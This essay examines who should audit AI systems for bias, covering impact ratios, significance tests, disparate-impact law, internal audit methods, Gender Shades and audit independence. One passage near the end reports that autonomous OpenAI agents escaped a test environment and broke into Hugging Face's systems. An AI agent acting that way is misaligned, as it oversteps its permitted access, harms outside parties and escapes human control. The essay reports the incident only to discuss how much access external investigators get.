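# Who should check AI systems for bias: outside auditors or the companies that build and use them

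## What a bias audit measures and who can carry one out

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system treats or affects groups of people differently in a harmful or unlawful way. Employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to, insure or treat. Bias can come from the data a system learned from, the characteristics it weighs, or the way an organisation acts on its output. Bias auditing is a new field. For *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, interviewed people in the field. Some of them feared a "wild west" that anyone could enter without proof of competence.

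### An audit of one hiring tool

Suppose a retailer advertises for store managers and gets applications from 100 men and 100 women. It uses a program licensed from a software firm to score each application from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview only people who score 70 or more. The software firm is the developer, the company that builds or sells the AI system. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions. A deployment is one use of a system, with its own settings, applicants and decision. If a hospital used the same program to screen nurses with a cut-off of 85, that would be another deployment.

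An auditor first decides whether to cover only the program or the whole path from advertisement to job offer, including the recruiters who see the scores. Auditing only the program is easier but leaves out a good deal. In 2025 Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues pointed out in *Auditing the Audits* that hiring often runs through several connected tools and human decisions, and that some people get in through personal contacts and never use the software. Here the auditor chooses to compare how men and women fare at one decision, the pass mark of 70.

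Then the auditor needs data. Historical data are records of the tool's use on real applicants. Test data are any other data, such as applications the auditor writes for the audit. A new tool has no historical data, and a small employer may have too little to support any conclusion, so auditors sometimes pool the records of several employers that use the same program. Pooling gives a larger sample, but the result may reflect very little of what happened at this retailer, which has its own cut-off and applicants.

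The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. The program may never have received that information, and applicants can decline to give it. New York City, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools, takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, proposed ending that reporting requirement. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reported the objection that such data can help both sides in a discrimination case.

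### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The basic measure in a bias audit is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system passes or recommends. If the system passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

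That number matters in the United States because of the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not it was intended. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so the retailer has not broken the rule. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the EEOC itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note.

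Some tools score applicants without setting a pass mark. For these tools, New York's law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top tenth, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

Missing labels make the result even less certain. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, then between 40 and 60 of 120 women passed, depending on how many of those 20 did. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues use this calculation to put bounds on published audit results, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group.

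Even with complete labels, an impact ratio gives no indication of whether luck could explain the gap. With 200 applicants, a tool that is equally likely to pass a man and a woman will still seldom pass exactly the same number of each. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one the auditor found. For two selection rates the usual choice is the two-proportion z-test:

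z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall selection rate. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a chance gap, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that size. In the example, p is 90/200 = 0.45, the typical chance gap is about 0.07, and z is 0.1 / 0.07, or about 1.42. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The retailer's gap is not significant. A fair tool would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in six.

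The ratio and the test can lead to opposite conclusions, as the same calculation shows for other numbers of applicants. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate.

| Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
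| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.16 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.49 | below 0.001 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.08 | below 0.001 |

With 20 people in each group, a ratio of 0.6 breaks the four-fifths rule, but the gap could be due to chance. A ratio of 0.9 satisfies the rule even when each group has 10,000 people and chance is no longer a believable explanation. An auditor therefore needs the ratio to measure the size of the gap and the z-test to check its reliability. The z-test is unreliable for very small groups, so statisticians use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly. An auditor who compares many groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm in every 20 comparisons.

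None of these figures reflects who would have made a good manager. An auditor with records of later job performance could instead compare the tool's error rates for men and women, though making error rates equal can make selection rates unequal.

### From the report to a remedy

An audit mainly produces a report on its method and findings, which the company may keep within management or share with investors, a regulator or the public. If the auditor found a gap between groups, the retailer can move the cut-off, have the developer remove an input or retrain the model, or stop using the tool. The most attractive remedy is often a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap.

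Comparing selection rates does not usually reveal why a gap between groups exists. Some companies also retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which earlier audit results may no longer hold. The DRCF heard that companies sometimes do too little after an audit, particularly because people harmed by a system have no way to get redress.

### Whether an unequal result is bias

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. A retailer would be doing this if its hiring program had a pass mark of 70 for men and 75 for women. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can also be unlawful discrimination because of its effects. For example, if the program deducts points for gaps in employment, and more of the women than of the men have taken years out to raise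 children, fewer women pass even though the program doesn't use sex in its calculation.

The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by US Justice Department lawyers who think the doctrine has gone too far, describes the case. Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to success in the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

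A case of this kind now has three steps, so even a very low impact ratio doesn't decide it alone. The women the retailer turned down would first have to show that a particular practice, here the deduction for employment gaps, causes the disparity. The retailer could then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The women could still win by showing that the retailer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

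People disagree about whether unequal results alone should count as bias. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that they should not. It says nearly every job requirement disadvantages one group or another, so an employer that is liable for unequal results will protect itself by adjusting its results, which means deciding by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The Office concludes that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that reading, the retailer's deduction for employment gaps would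 be lawful if it rationally served a valid business purpose and the women could offer no equally effective alternative.

The opposing argument, from *Griggs*, is that a needless barrier does harm whatever its maker intended. This argument is especially strong for software, which has no motives for a court to examine. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's retreat from disparate-impact cases and warned that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

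The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). However, the EEOC is moving to withdraw its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The plan has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's timetable set the withdrawal for January 2027 and let other federal agencies keep applying the guidelines. Auditors will have a use for selection rates either way, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

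### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, staff of the company that builds or uses the AI system check it. An audit is commissioned if the company chooses and pays an outside firm to do it, even if that firm has no stake in the product. An independent audit is done by an outsider whom the company does not choose or pay and cannot silence. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, makes much the same distinctions but calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. It counts consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte as second-party auditors, and journalists and unaffiliated researchers as third-party auditors.

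What auditors can find depends on what they can access. The DRCF distinguishes three levels of audit. A governance audit, or process audit, covers a company's policies and paperwork on how it tests its systems, who signs them off and what happens after a complaint. An empirical audit compares a system's inputs with its outputs, as in the retailer's case. A technical audit examines the system's source code, its training data and the goal that the engineers set for the model.

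Internal auditors have the best access, but the developer and the deployer each have access to different information. The software firm's staff can read the code and the training data, but may not know what cut-off the retailer chose or how its recruiters used the scores. The retailer's staff know both and can find out how the people they hired performed, but they usually cannot inspect the program itself. Companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and the public does not regard such audits as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

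A commissioned auditor sees what the client hands over. That can include code and applicant records under a confidentiality agreement, but some clients supply inconsistent documentation, as the DRCF heard in its interviews.

Independent auditors mostly work without access to a system's internal data or code. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and observed what the app recommended. The news organisation ProPublica compared predictions of reoffending from COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system, with what happened over the next two years, and reported racial bias. Such methods can expose a disparity without revealing its cause. They also carry legal risk. Researchers at New York University who studied political disinformation on Facebook faced legal threats. Some regulators, however, can demand data and code by law. The Australian competition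 authority inspected the ranking algorithm of the travel site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

Some people think companies should check their own AI systems for bias. They argue that, except in a few narrowly regulated industries, deployments differ too much for any standard outside audit, so the work depends on company leaders and the values they enforce. Others want outsiders to do the checking because they don't trust a company under pressure for profit to check itself. Under a third approach, companies test their own deployments, outside reviewers check that testing, and the law determines what both must do and who gets to see the results.

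## The case for leaving bias to the company

The argument for leaving bias checks to companies runs roughly as follows:

1. Bias is a property of a system in use, so nobody can find all of it by examining the software alone.
2. Uses differ in their purpose, the people they affect, the data they draw on and the threshold for a decision.
3. A standard audit gives meaningful results only when the uses it covers are alike.
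4. Only the people who run a deployment know it well enough to judge it.
5. A few regulated industries, mainly finance and insurance, are exceptions because they already have common rules and supervisors.
6. Everywhere else, company leaders have to decide what counts as fair and make their staff keep to it.

The retailer's hiring program shows why this is plausible. At a cut-off of 70, the women's impact ratio was 0.8. If the retailer raised the cut-off to 85, perhaps only 20 of the 100 men and 10 of the 100 women would pass, and the ratio would fall to 0.5 even though the software hadn't changed. A hospital using the same software to screen nurses would have different applicants and more to lose from a bad choice, so it would learn very little from the retailer's audit.

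### Who makes the argument

Few people defend all six steps in one place. Trade groups defend most of them, usually when a government is considering compulsory audits. One such group, BSA, represents business software firms including Microsoft, Oracle and Workday. When New York City drafted rules for its law on hiring tools, BSA argued in its 2022 *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Proposed Rules* that AI has so many uses that "only a flexible, risk management approach will be successful". BSA also welcomed that the draft let a company's own staff do the audit if they had no part in developing or using the tool. The final rules required an outside auditor.

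In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on how to hold AI companies accountable. The HR Policy Association, a group for personnel chiefs at large employers, warned against a one-size-fits-all approach in *Association Submits Comments to Commerce Department* because companies use AI in hiring in "markedly different ways". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability* (2023) expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit. The Chamber wanted companies to regulate themselves at every stage of a system's life, with money and backing from senior executives. It thought they had good reason to, because a harmful system exposes them to lawsuits and damages their reputation. It accepted that banks and insurers already have their own regulators.

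Consultants and vendors often say that leaders must supply the values. In *Leading your organization to responsible AI*, McKinsey told chief executives in 2019 that their responsibility went beyond obeying the law. In TriNet's *Harnessing AI's Potential for a Responsible Future of Work*, a speaker discussing the work of Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, said that defining what good looks like "comes from leadership and from people". The speaker gave the example of a large cloud provider that sells facial recognition and tells customers which values it tests the product against. The provider accepts no responsibility for how the product performs outside those values, so they limit what the company has to answer for as well as guiding its staff.

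The Digital Chamber, another trade group, told the Federal Trade Commission that its members already run bias tests and fix problems to meet legal, contractual and internal standards, according to Beaudet. The group was objecting to a draft policy statement in which the Commission treated bias mitigation as potentially deceptive.

BSA accepts a legal duty to look for bias but opposes requiring companies to hire outside auditors or publish their results. In its 2023 *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA called for a federal law that would require developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses. An impact assessment is an internal review of what could go wrong with a system and what the company has done about it. Companies would do one before launch and every year afterwards. They would keep the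 results confidential, certify for themselves that they had done the work, and show the assessments to a regulator who was investigating them.

### Why the same software can be fair in one place and unfair in another

The best support for judging each use separately comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), who were not arguing against audits. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they criticised the way computer scientists working on fairness describe a program by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it. They argued that fairness belongs to a whole social system, such as a court or an employer's hiring process, and that the program is only one part of it.

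Their main example is a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will not turn up in court. Its developer might guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity will stay below some level. But judges decide who goes free, and they follow some scores and ignore others. If a judge overrides the score more often for defendants of one race, the guarantee may be worthless. The same thing can happen at the retailer. If the program passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 1. If the recruiters then turn away ten of the women who passed because of gaps in their employment, the ratio for the whole process is 0.8.

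Selbst and colleagues also warn that a design that is fair in one setting may not be fair in another, even between two courts that use a tool for the same purpose, because local concerns about fairness differ. The most serious type of error can change too. In hiring, wrongly passing a résumé wastes an interview, but wrongly rejecting one leaves the applicant no further chance. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling someone dangerous can keep that person in jail. No formula can settle which error matters more. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) similarly argues that focusing on the distribution of results hides the conditions that produced them.

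*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers using the same model from the same vendor can disagree about whether New York's law covers them. Coverage depends on how much the model's score counts in each employer's decisions.

All this is strong evidence that bias depends on how a system is used, but much weaker evidence that company leaders should decide what is fair. Selbst and colleagues see fairness as politically contested and think communities should be able to define their norms together. They note that companies that build risk-assessment tools are trying to settle the definition of fairness, while the people affected often have little say. They advise including at least one human or institutional element in the analysis, such as the judge, and being clear about which parts of the system the analysis covers. An outside auditor with enough access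 could also follow that advice.

### How a serious internal audit works

Besides having better access, insiders can change a design before it harms anyone, whereas outside auditors usually examine a system after its release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for using the insiders' advantage. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google.

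"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" explains its internal audit procedure through an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The consultancy has published five principles, including fairness and privacy, and its auditors check each project against them in five stages.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, who it might affect and what has happened with similar products elsewhere. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which describes the possible harms and their severity. At this point, the worst outcome for the photo booth looks like a disappointed customer, while a bad abuse-screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

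In the mapping stage, the auditors work out who is building the system and how its parts fit together. They interview the engineers, because individually sensible decisions can still add up to a bad product. They then produce a list of the people involved, a map of the development process and a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a design could fail. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because it may fail autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

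Next the auditors collect documents. They use a checklist to find missing records, and they can make the engineers write them. The records include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The smile detector's datasheet shows that the people in the training photographs are fairly balanced by sex but that about 78% are 45 or younger.

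The auditors then test the system with inputs designed to make it fail. They might feed the child-abuse tool a range of invented family profiles to find out whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They record the results and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity in a chart.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the test results with the company's principles. They agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing problems, put the project's records into a single history file and write a summary report for management. The smile detector might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with a screen that asks customers for permission. The company might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

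This is far more thorough than calculating an impact ratio, and an outsider who tested only the finished product would miss much of what it could uncover. But both clients are fictional, so the paper offers no evidence that a real company would cancel a profitable project. It also doesn't specify how close two groups' results must be before a system is acceptable. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". They say that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. Consumer Reports (2023), which advocates outside audits, still called internal audits a possible first step, to be combined with adversarial audits from outside.

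### What made auditing hard at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) follows an audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published ethical principles for AI in November 2020, and the audit compared its practices with those principles in late 2021.

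This was a commissioned process audit. An outside firm reviewed documents and questioned staff, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, but nobody tested an AI system. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the company wrote the standard and its staff prepared the evidence, so the study shows what happens when leaders set values and try to apply them across a large firm.

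AstraZeneca's first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only "large scale analytics". The company settled for a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in data analysis. The company still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects they examined.

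Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. AstraZeneca let each business area develop its own way of governing AI, provided it respected the common principles. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), co-written by AstraZeneca employees, describes the same arrangement. After the company had promoted the principles for about a year, staff in some parts of it still did not know about the document that explained how to comply with them.

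Software from other companies was even harder to audit. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data." The employee had already tried to get it from the outside partner and failed. Mökander and Floridi worried that a company with strict rules for its own systems and loose ones for purchased systems would outsource its riskier projects.

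Finally, it was difficult to tell whether any of this made the systems fairer. The auditors' open-ended questions led to better discussions than a checklist would have, and the approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles. But a review of procedures cannot establish how a system affects people. One employee was surprised that the questions were all about assumptions and paperwork, and asked what they had to do with AI.

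The study weakens the claim that insiders know their deployments well enough to judge them. AstraZeneca's staff knew how they used a purchased system, but not always what had gone into it. The study also suggests that the variety of AI uses within a company is a problem for its leaders as well as for outside auditors, because a chief executive who wants one standard of fairness has to make it work in both research and sales.

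### Whether variety is a reason to trust the company

Even if deployments differ as much as the trade groups say, that does not show that companies should check themselves, because a common procedure can be applied differently in each case. US regulators classify medical devices by intended use, so tongue depressors and deep brain implants fall under one system, but the implants need much stricter design controls. In a disparate-impact case, a court asks every employer whether the disputed practice is job-related, and the answer depends on the job.

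Evidence from defenders of company-run checks also suggests that a common approach can be adapted to different systems. Raji and colleagues apply the same five audit stages to a photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool. AstraZeneca's auditors had one objective for the whole company but varied how they checked each business area. Mökander and Floridi recommend that a firm check legal compliance uniformly and also conduct a more open-ended review of risks, which each department adapts to its work. A similar approach could work across firms, though outside auditors would find it harder to get access and would face even more variety.

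Trade groups also accept common procedures when they are voluntary or internal. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2023) wrote to two senators praising the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for being "use-case agnostic". BSA recommends a single framework for impact assessments of high-risk systems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out such audits, proposes a general method but stresses that it needs a wider system of institutions around it.

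BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mostly say that outside audits are premature. BSA objected in 2023 that auditors had too few agreed standards and no professional body to oversee them. It urged industry and government to develop more standards, and the Chamber wanted further research and standardisation. These are reasons to wait, but waiting would achieve nothing if deployments differed too much for any standard to fit.

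A defender of company checks could answer that a common procedure is too vague to be worth much, because two auditors might follow the same five stages but compare different groups, choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on how much results vary between deployments. But somebody still has to choose the groups and measures, and variety alone is no reason for that to be the company. The defender would also have to argue that insiders know best. Part of their advantage comes from rules about who may see the data, which a law or a contract can change.

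### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Even if outside audits are possible, they may do more harm than good. Business groups made this case against AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that help make important decisions about people. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements for third-party auditors "unworkable, unnecessary, and unjustified" (CalChamber, 2025).

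One objection is cost. In *Ad substantiation* (2025), written to support its advertisements against the bill, the technology trade group TechNet predicted that businesses, especially small ones with thin margins, would pass the cost of audits on to customers. The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year of one person's time, and tested no models. Four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the company's AI governance in place. Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate that certifying one system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of its development cost. Critics of the Act thought this too low. A small shop could not afford an audit like AstraZeneca's, but a thorough internal audit also takes staff time. The cost argument is strongest against auditing every small deployment in depth, whether the auditors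 are internal or external.

The coalition also complained that AB 1018 would make companies give confidential information, and perhaps trade secrets, to an auditing firm without adequate protection, according to CalChamber (2025). BSA added that auditors may need customers' personal data, and that access to the system creates a security risk. Confidentiality agreements can reduce these risks but not remove them. A process audit needs less sensitive material, as Mökander and Floridi note, but it also reveals less about how a system treats people.

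BSA's most interesting objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none. Without agreed standards, a company can shop around for the auditor with the most favourable methods and scope, and the public may then trust a system that nobody has properly tested. This is a good argument against commissioned audits, but it applies at least as much to internal ones, where the company chooses the auditors and can set their methods and scope. To address public mistrust, BSA proposes letting companies certify that they have assessed their own systems, which would give the public even less evidence to judge those systems by.

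Outside audits do not seem to have been the main issue for opponents of AB 1018. OCBC (2026), a business group in Orange County, reported that by late August 2026 legislators had removed the requirements for impact assessments and third-party audits. The coalition still opposed the bill. Its biggest complaint, according to CalChamber (2026), was that the bill covered tools that assist human decision-makers as well as tools that replace them. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the argument from context, since the recruiter who reads a score is part of the context in which bias arises. The bill failed to pass the state Senate before the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

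BSA also argues that internal checks are more honest when they are confidential, because staff may look less hard for problems if they know that a regulator or the public will read their findings. When New York proposed that employers publish selection rates and impact ratios, BSA asked for a summary statement instead, partly because bad figures might discourage people in the groups that a tool selected less often from applying.

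The point about candour is believable, but it conflicts with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's claim that companies will avoid harm to protect their reputations. Bias can damage a company's reputation only if people outside the company find out about it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *NTIA comments on AI accountability* (2023) similarly argues that markets should normally hold companies to account and that firms can attract customers with voluntary audits. But the retailer's customers never see its hiring program. The applicants it rejects may not know that a program scored them, and they have no way to compare their results with anyone else's.

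## The case for outside auditors

The main argument for outside auditors is that a company checking its own AI system for bias has a conflict of interest. Finding bias creates problems for the company, while any bias it misses harms the people the system treats badly. Suppose the retailer's analysts discover that raising the cut-off to 85 has pushed the women's impact ratio down to 0.5. The retailer now has to retrain the program or interview more people, and it has a document that could hurt it in court. If the analysts never do the calculation, the retailer avoids all of this, and the women it rejected will probably never find out.

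A second argument applies even to honest companies. People who build a system together tend to share assumptions, so they test for the failures they have already thought of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes both arguments about the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It describes pressure on safety staff to narrow a review or sign it off early to ship a product on time. It also cites research on groupthink, where members of a close team keep doubts to themselves, and treats the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

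Internal critics also depend on the company for their jobs. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of Google, which blocked researchers on its own AI team from publishing criticism of large language models and dismissed them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, had co-written the internal audit procedure illustrated with the imaginary photo booth about a year before they left. Google gave a different account of both departures. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

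These cases show that a company can silence its own auditors, but not how often this happens. Deborah Raji was lead author on both "Outsider Oversight" and the paper on internal audits. She and her colleagues still think internal audits are worth having, but they object to relying on them alone.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside audit of AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' help, because anyone could pay to send pictures to the programs over the internet. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted the faces by sex and by skin tone, which they rated on a six-point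 scale from dermatology.

Overall, the programs got between 6% and 12% of the faces wrong. No program had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women ran from 20.8% to 34.7%. Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's program misjudged 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

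Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the programs again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested programs from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
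|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, were about as bad in 2018 as the others had been at first. This suggests that public criticism made a difference, but nobody chose at random which companies to name. There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have concentrated on those.

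Amazon objected at the time that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is, and that the auditors had used an old version of its software. Both audits also tested a developer's product on clear portraits of politicians, not in deployment, so a defender of company checks could fairly say that the results don't show how many people a particular shop or police force misidentified. Still, a program that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women in good photographs is a poor starting point for any use that depends on it, and its buyers had reason to want to know about those errors.

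Outside testers don't always test for the right thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been testing companies' face recognition programs for years, but as Raji and colleagues point out, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after "Gender Shades" was published. In 2019, it found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

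Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps its promises. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in how it showed job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that it was still doing so. However, famous audits are a biased sample, since an audit that finds nothing seldom makes the news. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues for more disclosure, but says only that well-publicised audits have "occasionally" led companies to change their models.

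### What happens when the company pays the auditor

Even "Gender Shades" was not perfectly independent, because Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when it came out. But Microsoft didn't commission the audit or control what it covered. In most audits of commercial AI systems, the company being audited hires the auditor. The best evidence on how that affects the results comes from pollution control.

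Gujarat, a state in western India, requires heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these rechecks.

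Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. They also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful about the factories under the new ones. Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between factories. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

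The trial can't show which change mattered most, because they were all introduced together. Pollution audits are also much simpler than bias audits. A pollution auditor takes a reading from a chimney and compares it with a legal limit, and someone else can repeat the reading. A second auditor can also easily recheck an impact ratio if they have the same records. But deciding whether the retailer should deduct points for a gap in employment requires judgement, so a recheck would catch a false calculation more reliably than a convenient judgement.

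HireVue, a US company that sells software for assessing job applicants through video interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to conduct an audit. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the audit's scope, and its own public relations staff handled the publicity. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

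ORCAA's findings may have been correct, but applicants had no way to judge them, and HireVue could still use ORCAA's name in its publicity. Another hiring software firm, pymetrics, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and little happens afterwards.

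Companies can sometimes invoke an outsider's authority without hiring anyone. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union, which had criticized the company.

Companies still set the terms of outside investigations in 2026, as one security case shows. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

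### How to make outside auditors more independent

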